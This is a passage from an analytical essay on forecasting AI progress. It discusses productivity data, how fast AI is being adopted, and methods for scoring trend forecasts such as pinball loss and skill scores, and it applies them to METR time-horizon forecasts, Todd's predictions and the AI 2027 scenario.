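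A technology's direct contribution to growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its own productivity growth. An industry that makes up 1% of the economy and improves by 35% a year adds 0.35 percentage points. If its prices fall as fast as it improves and people buy no more of its product, its share and its contribution both halve about every two years. Similarly, if light per dollar doubles every three years, as with the hypothetical lamps, a household that spends 1% of its income on light and never uses more of it can save at most 1% of its income, however long the doubling continues.

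The steady growth of US income per person therefore supports two opposite readings. One is that AI will leave the trend unchanged, as electricity and computers did. The other is that the trend was steady because new technologies kept replacing those whose contribution was fading, so steady total growth is a poor measure of how much any one technology changed. Neither reading shows what would happen if a technology affected most kinds of work at once. Electricity and computers still needed people for most tasks, which limited each technology's share of the work. The comparison with them weakens as AI becomes able to do longer tasks without help.

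### What US productivity can show so far

US nonfarm business output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years, so there is no sign of a recent acceleration.

However, it is only weak evidence against one. If yearly growth fluctuates by 1.5 percentage points around its underlying rate, as in the earlier turning-point test, a reading of 2.1% is compatible with an underlying rate from about −1% to 5%. Statisticians may also revise the figure substantially, as they did in the 1990s.

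The 2.1% figure makes a huge immediate effect from AI unlikely. If AI had already raised underlying growth from 1.5% to 6.5%, a reading that low would occur about once in 600 years.

Most estimates are far smaller. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of work that AI would profitably affect within ten years, 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14%, which gives a total productivity gain of 0.66%, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Even an effect ten times as large could go undetected by the tests for decades. The 4.6% figure came from judgements about what AI could do in 2023, before agents could complete hours of work, so it is probably much too low for 2026. The method still shows that, besides the time horizon, a forecaster needs to know how much work AI affects and how much money it saves on that work.

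Adoption can also lower measured productivity at first. If a company puts 5% of its staff to work on reorganising around AI, it produces about 5% less per hour until the new arrangement raises output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. It plausibly explains why the benefits of computers appeared late, but productivity figures would look just as weak if the reorganisation were failing.

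### How fast can adoption go?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption will set the pace of AI's economic effects. A better model can come out in a few months, but companies then have to build products around it, and people and institutions have to change how they work. Hospitals and banks also need evidence that a system is safe, and someone has to be liable when it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest effects to take decades, whatever happens to benchmark scores.

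AI may spread faster than earlier technologies because many people can use it without new equipment. A factory that switched to electricity needed wiring, motors and often a new building, whereas an office worker can use AI on an existing computer. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), found that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, but adopted the newer ones sooner. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in 2024 that nearly 40% of working-age US adults had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, a faster start than the personal computer's.

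Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users exaggerates adoption, because many use AI only occasionally. In the same survey, AI assisted 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Their objection is a good one for the 2024 figures, but heavier use has since grown quickly, at least in AI companies. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September, though part of the rise may reflect a switch to more expensive models.

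Those researchers are close to the best possible case for adoption, since they build the technology and face few outside rules on using it. Even so, the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day, almost ten times the median. If people with the same employer and tools differ this much, a hospital or a law firm could take years to catch up.

Revenue is a better guide to AI's effect on the wider economy, because customers pay for AI only when they think it is worth the price. OpenAI's annualised revenue of over $40 billion is less than 0.05% of world output. If it kept tripling every year, it would take about three years to approach 1%. Revenue understates the benefit to customers who would have paid more, but it is hard to see how AI could transform the economy by 2027 while so little of the world's spending goes to it. An effect in the early 2030s would fit this growth rate,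 and would still be much faster than the four decades electricity took.

The adoption argument is weaker as a forecast of AI progress itself. AI can speed up AI research before hospitals and banks adopt it, because that research takes place mostly in a handful of companies that already use agents heavily. Capability could therefore accelerate for years before the effect shows up in US productivity figures.

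## Scoring trend forecasts

Forecasters disagree about how much historical data to use, whether to damp a trend, and how soon to conclude that a trend has turned. Scoring past forecasts is the obvious way to settle these disputes, but the usual ways of reporting errors work badly for quantities that grow exponentially.

### Errors as ratios

Suppose a forecaster predicts that a measure will reach 800. If it reaches 1,600, the forecast is 800 too low, and if it reaches 400, the forecast is 400 too high. Yet both forecasts are wrong by one doubling. The error in logarithms,

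e = ln(actual/forecast),

treats them alike, at 0.69 and −0.69. Dividing e by the growth rate turns it into time. One doubling is three years of progress for the invented lamps and 3.6 months for METR's time horizon, so the same error in level can be a large or a small error in timing. For test scores, which have a ceiling, the difference in log-odds does the same job.

### Scoring a range

A forecaster who states a 20th and an 80th percentile expects the outcome to fall between them 60% of the time. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall within the stated ranges, and comparing it with 60% tests calibration. But a forecaster can easily get 60% coverage with uninformative forecasts, by giving an infinitely wide range on six questions out of ten and an extremely narrow one on the rest.

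Pinball loss also penalises ranges that are too wide. If q is the logarithm of the stated percentile, y is the logarithm of the outcome, and τ is the percentile as a fraction, the loss is

- τ(y − q) if the outcome is above the percentile
- (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below.

For an 80th percentile, τ is 0.8. Raising q slightly reduces the penalty by 0.8 per unit when the outcome is higher than q and increases it by 0.2 per unit when the outcome is lower. On average, these effects balance when the outcome has a 20% chance of being higher than q, which makes q the 80th percentile. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Statisticians call scores with this property proper.

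The continuous ranked probability score is twice the average pinball loss over all percentiles. When a forecast is a single number, the score equals the absolute error, so it can be used to compare forecasters who give ranges with those who give single numbers.

A loss means little without a benchmark, because some measures are much easier to forecast than others. Skill is

1 − (forecaster's loss / benchmark's loss).

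A forecast has a skill of 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it only matches the benchmark, and less than 0 if it does worse. The usual benchmark is the persistence forecast. A high skill score can reflect a weak benchmark, as in Garrett's *Long-run evolution of the global economy* (2015). Garrett's model treats civilisation as a heat engine. Given data from the 1950s, it reproduced growth in world output and energy use in 2000–2010 with a skill above 90% relative to persistence in trends. But the 1950s were an unusual starting point because, by Garrett's own account, huge fossil fuel discoveries were driving a burst of growth that has now nearly ended. Garrett also says the coming century may be harder to forecast. The model was tested on only one such period, and Garrett already knew the outcome.

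### A forecast of METR's time horizon

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any AI model would have at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40.

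The persistence forecast depends on the start date chosen for the trend. On METR's old tasks, the doubling time was 196 days when measured from 2019 but 109 days when measured from 2024. Over the 402 days from the release of Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026, a five-hour time horizon would grow to roughly 20 hours at the slower rate and 60 hours at the faster one.

In the table, each of these benchmarks has the same relative width as Cotra's forecast. The table also includes a forecaster who thinks the two trends are equally likely to continue and therefore needs a wider range. Each loss is the sum of the losses at the three percentiles.

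| Forecast | 20th percentile, median, 80th percentile (hours) | Loss if the outcome is 17.4 hours | Loss if 60 hours | Loss if 90 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 15, 24, 40 | 0.36 | 1.06 | 1.67 |
| Trend since 2019 | 12.5, 20, 33 | 0.27 | 1.33 | 1.94 |
| Trend since 2024 | 37.5, 60, 100 | 1.58 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Equal mix of the two trends | 17, 35, 71 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

For example, Cotra's loss for an outcome of 60 hours is

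0.2 × ln(60/15) + 0.5 × ln(60/24) + 0.8 × ln(60/40) = 0.28 + 0.46 + 0.32 = 1.06.

The lowest outcome in the table is the highest figure in METR's data file as of early October. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists it as about 17.4 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in April. That outcome would be correct only if AI had made no progress since. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of about 110 days, which implies about 60 hours at the end of the year if extrapolated from Opus 4.5, or about 90 if extrapolated from Mythos Preview.

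If the answer is 60 hours, Cotra's loss is 20% lower than that of the trend since 2019, but more than five times that of the trend since 2024. Cotra gave the faster trend little weight, since the forecast of 24 hours is a sixth of the way from the slower trend's 20 hours to the faster trend's 60 on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's stated range implies about a 6% chance of 60 hours or more, and about a 1% chance of 90 or more.

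In February, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks that were estimated to take people more than eight hours, though it solved only four of them reliably. By early March, Cotra had revised the forecast, saying it was no longer very plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, and guessing that the horizon would be over 100 hours.

The January forecast was probably too low, but nobody can score it exactly. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it used until November. The 95% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55.1 hours. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.48 in natural logarithms, nearly as large as the 0.58 implied by Cotra's forecast. A forecast of the horizon METR measures has to allow for measurement error as well as uncertainty about the true horizon. Combining the two would widen Cotra's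 60% range from 15–40 hours to about 13–45. ErnestScribbler found that the measurement intervals should be 14% wider to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people.

A record also tends to be too high, because it is the largest of several noisy measurements. Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours in February, while Metavert gives 6.4 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro from the same month and 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4 from March. Some of the gap may be luck. The record could also be too low if METR skips the best model, and its page listed several notable models it had not measured, including GPT-5.5.

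The difference in ability between AIs with 60-hour and 100-hour horizons may also be smaller than it looks. Cotra argues that most projects that take months are bundles of shorter tasks, so an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. The measured horizon would then rise sharply without a comparable advance in ability, and a forecaster could score well or badly for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI progress.

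### How a track record can mislead

A long list of scored forecasts usually contains much less evidence than its length suggests, partly because the forecasts overlap. Thirty years of data allow 21 ten-year forecasts, one starting each year, but only three periods that don't overlap. Two forecasts made a year apart share nine of their ten years, so an unexpected event in one of those years makes both wrong. The hindcasts of technology costs had to use simulation to account for this overlap.

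Forecasts of different things can also fail together because they share a cause. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average of n errors is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred forecasts are worth about two. AI forecasts are a clear case, since one better model raises scores in mathematics and programming at once, and probably revenue too.

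It takes roughly thirty forecasts, even fully independent ones, to distinguish a forecaster whose 80% ranges contain 80% of outcomes from one whose ranges contain 60%. Few people have made thirty unrelated technology forecasts and seen the results. Checking one forecast repeatedly doesn't help. Von Foerster's population formula passed its checks for decades, but it was a single forecast, and the early checks came before the steep final rise it predicted.

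Revisions to a measure can change a forecast's score after the event. In March 2026, a METR note on modelling assumptions suggested that its 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, though anything from no increase to 50% could not be ruled out. According to the note, capping task lengths at eight hours would reduce the 50% horizons by 10–15%. Changes of this size matter little to a forecast of the doubling time, but they could decide a bet on whether the horizon passes three hours by a given date. One remedy is to forecast how much a measure will grow between two dates and compute both values by the same method when scoring.

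The choice of questions introduces another bias. People write forecasting questions about whatever is in the news, which for AI tends to be benchmarks where models have started to improve but still have far to go. They write fewer questions about benchmarks where progress has stalled. A forecaster who is too optimistic about AI in general could therefore score well on the published questions.

### Forecasts made decades ahead

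In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to judge which had happened. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications had come true, but fewer than half had in each of the other fields. If "very likely" meant a probability of 80% or more, Kahn and Wiener were well calibrated only about computers and communications.

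Albright credits that success to the long, steady improvement in the underlying components. This is some evidence for trend forecasting, because computing was the field with the most reliable trend. But there were fewer independent successes than it appears, because cheap chips made most of those innovations possible. The items on the list also vary greatly in difficulty. The first, "multiple applications of lasers", was almost certain to happen, while another is human hibernation for months or years.

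Carie Mullins and colleagues at the Tauri Group, a US consultancy, checked hundreds of technology forecasts from many sources. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), they tested whether nine features of a forecast were related to its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Events that experts had predicted were the most likely to have happened at all, but quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters expected events too early about as often as too late.

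That last result is useful when judging claims that forecasters are always too cautious or always too excited. The comparison between methods is weaker evidence, because the forecasters chose their own questions. People extend trends when they have good data, which are most common for technologies that change steadily. Experts get the questions that lack such data, so their forecasts might be less accurate because their questions were harder.

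Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for evidence about forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found little he could use. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reports that many old forecasts are too vague to judge, and that the data to check the precise ones can be hard to find. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so their calibration can't be assessed. The forecasts usually lack a benchmark too, so a high hit rate could mean good forecasting or easy questions. Muehlhauser concludes that past attempts reveal little about how well long-range forecasting works, not that it is impossible.

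The National Research Council suggests judging forecasts by whether they led people to make better decisions, rather than by accuracy. This is reasonable in principle, because a forecast of a shortage is useful if it leads a government to prevent the shortage, even though the forecast then turns out wrong. In practice, this standard is even harder to apply than accuracy, because it requires knowing what people would have decided without the forecast.

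### Experts and models on the cost of energy

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing experts and models on the same question. They collected experts' past estimates of what six energy technologies would cost, generated model forecasts using only the data available at various past dates, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. The models included versions of Moore's law and Wright's law.

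Overall, the models' ranges contained the actual cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it. For costs in 2030, experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models did, so they still seem overconfident.

But the models and the experts both underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because government policy and growing markets changed the whole energy sector. The six results therefore share a cause and are closer to one or two independent trials than to six. They are stronger evidence for trusting a model's *range* over an expert's than for trusting its central forecast. Researchers also chose the models after decades in which energy costs had often followed such trends, which gave the models an advantage that no statistical method can remove.

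### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

The record of AI forecasts is much shorter. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts covering about eighteen months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

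Todd also scored his own forecasts, made for a panel in August 2025:

| Measure | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours (range about 5–9) | About 3 hours in April 2026 |
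| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion | OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion by July 2026 |

Most of the panel had expected even lower benchmark scores and an 80% horizon of three hours. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell inside his ranges, and the other two were much too slow. If those were 80% ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time. The size of the misses is more informative than their number. The FrontierMath forecast is already too low by 3.5 in log-odds, equivalent to the gap between scores of 15% and 85%.

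Todd describes the time horizon forecast as on track, but it may turn out too low. METR says the trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar. If the 80% horizon has doubled every 110 days, it will end the year between 10 and 16 hours, above the top of Todd's range.

The direction of an error shouldn't decide which forecast was better, as the revenue forecasts illustrate. Superforecasters expected revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, which was already too low by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion may be too high. The midpoint between the two on a logarithmic scale is $142 billion. If both questions cover the same companies and year-end revenue is below that midpoint, the superforecasters will score better, even though their forecast was too low.

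The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve an unsolved problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%. Forecasters could not read this result directly off a trend line. Benchmark scores in mathematics were rising quickly, but forecasters had to judge how far those gains would carry over to original research, and Todd had expected research ability to lag further behind the scores.

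Slower change in the wider world was easier to predict than AI capabilities. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. The claim that "almost everyone underestimated AI" is therefore accurate for capabilities but misleading as a general rule.

### Averaging two trends

One of the two reasons Todd gives for his early errors is that he treated equal percentage-point gains on benchmarks as equally hard. In log-odds, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score that has doubled is a sign of rapid progress.

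In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress then followed the faster trend.

The midpoint is the right median if both trends are equally likely to continue, but the range should include both. In the table of losses for METR's horizon, the equal mix has a range of 17 to 71 hours, compared with 15 to 40 for Cotra. It never has the lowest loss, but its worst loss, 1.00, is well below the worst of the other three forecasts. If a forecaster averages the medians but keeps the narrow range, the outcome will probably fall outside it whichever trend continues.

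### Grading a scenario by its pace

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) score the *AI 2027* scenario, which they helped write, by how fast the world is moving through it, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. In February they put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July they had raised the estimate to about 75%. At 75%, an event that the scenario places 20 months after its start would arrive after about 27 months.

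The 65% figure comes from averaging over categories. The mean across individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figure, and averaging by category makes sense if predictions within a category tend to be right or wrong together.

Individual results also varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion the scenario predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the way from 72% to 85%.

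The grade for the time-horizon forecast depends on which version of the forecast is scored. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 66% of the pace predicted in the graph that the team originally published. But that graph contained an error, and measured against a central trajectory from the team's April 2025 model, the pace was 104%. The 104% figure is a fair test of the model, but 66% is the right score for the forecast as readers saw it, because a scoring system that let forecasters replace a published curve with the one they had intended would be far too generous.

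Scoring a forecast by its pace can also make an error in level look small. The published graph reached four hours by the end of 2025, but Metavert lists GPT-5.2, released that December, at about 66 minutes, so the graph was almost fourfold too high. A persistence forecast would have done much better. OpenAI's o3 had an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes in April 2025, and at METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, this would have grown to about 45 minutes by December, a third too low. METR changed its tasks in between, but that is unlikely to account for the difference.

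Todd notes that *AI 2027* described the outcome its writers thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecasts. They should therefore have expected a grade below 100%. Even so, the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

### Trend models or only the latest trend?

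These results support extending trends rather than relying on intuition. Models forecast energy costs better than experts did, and forecasters who expected rapid AI progress to continue did better than those who expected it to fade. It is less clear whether the results also support extending the most recent trend.

The trend since 2024 is predicting METR's time horizon in 2026 much better than the trend since 2019. If the horizon is 60 hours at the end of the year, that outcome is about six times as probable under the more recent trend, assuming the forecasts from both trends are as wide as Cotra's. That ratio is substantial evidence about this measure in this year, but it counts as only one trial. Todd's benchmark forecasts add little to it because the same AI models produced the benchmark results.

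The ranking was different a year earlier. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate. Forecasters who had expected growth to speed up sharply in the first half of 2025 did worse than those who extended the older trend with a modest adjustment.

In earlier cases, the rule of following the latest trend failed badly. In 2018, OpenAI estimated that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Extrapolating from that estimate would have given a forecast for GPT-3's training compute about 275 times too high. By comparison, using the trend since 2019 to forecast METR's time horizon would be off by a factor of three if the horizon is 60 hours at the end of the year. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts are also evidence against the rule, because their forecasts across dozens of technologies improved as they used more years of data.

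Extrapolating the recent trend gives better forecasts than extrapolating the longer one after a real turning point, but worse forecasts when the latest data are a fluctuation. Scores from 2025 and 2026 cover a period just after what was probably a real turning point, so they favor the recent trend. A fairer test would fix both extrapolation rules in advance and apply them at regular intervals to many unrelated measures, including ones that nobody writes forecasting questions about.
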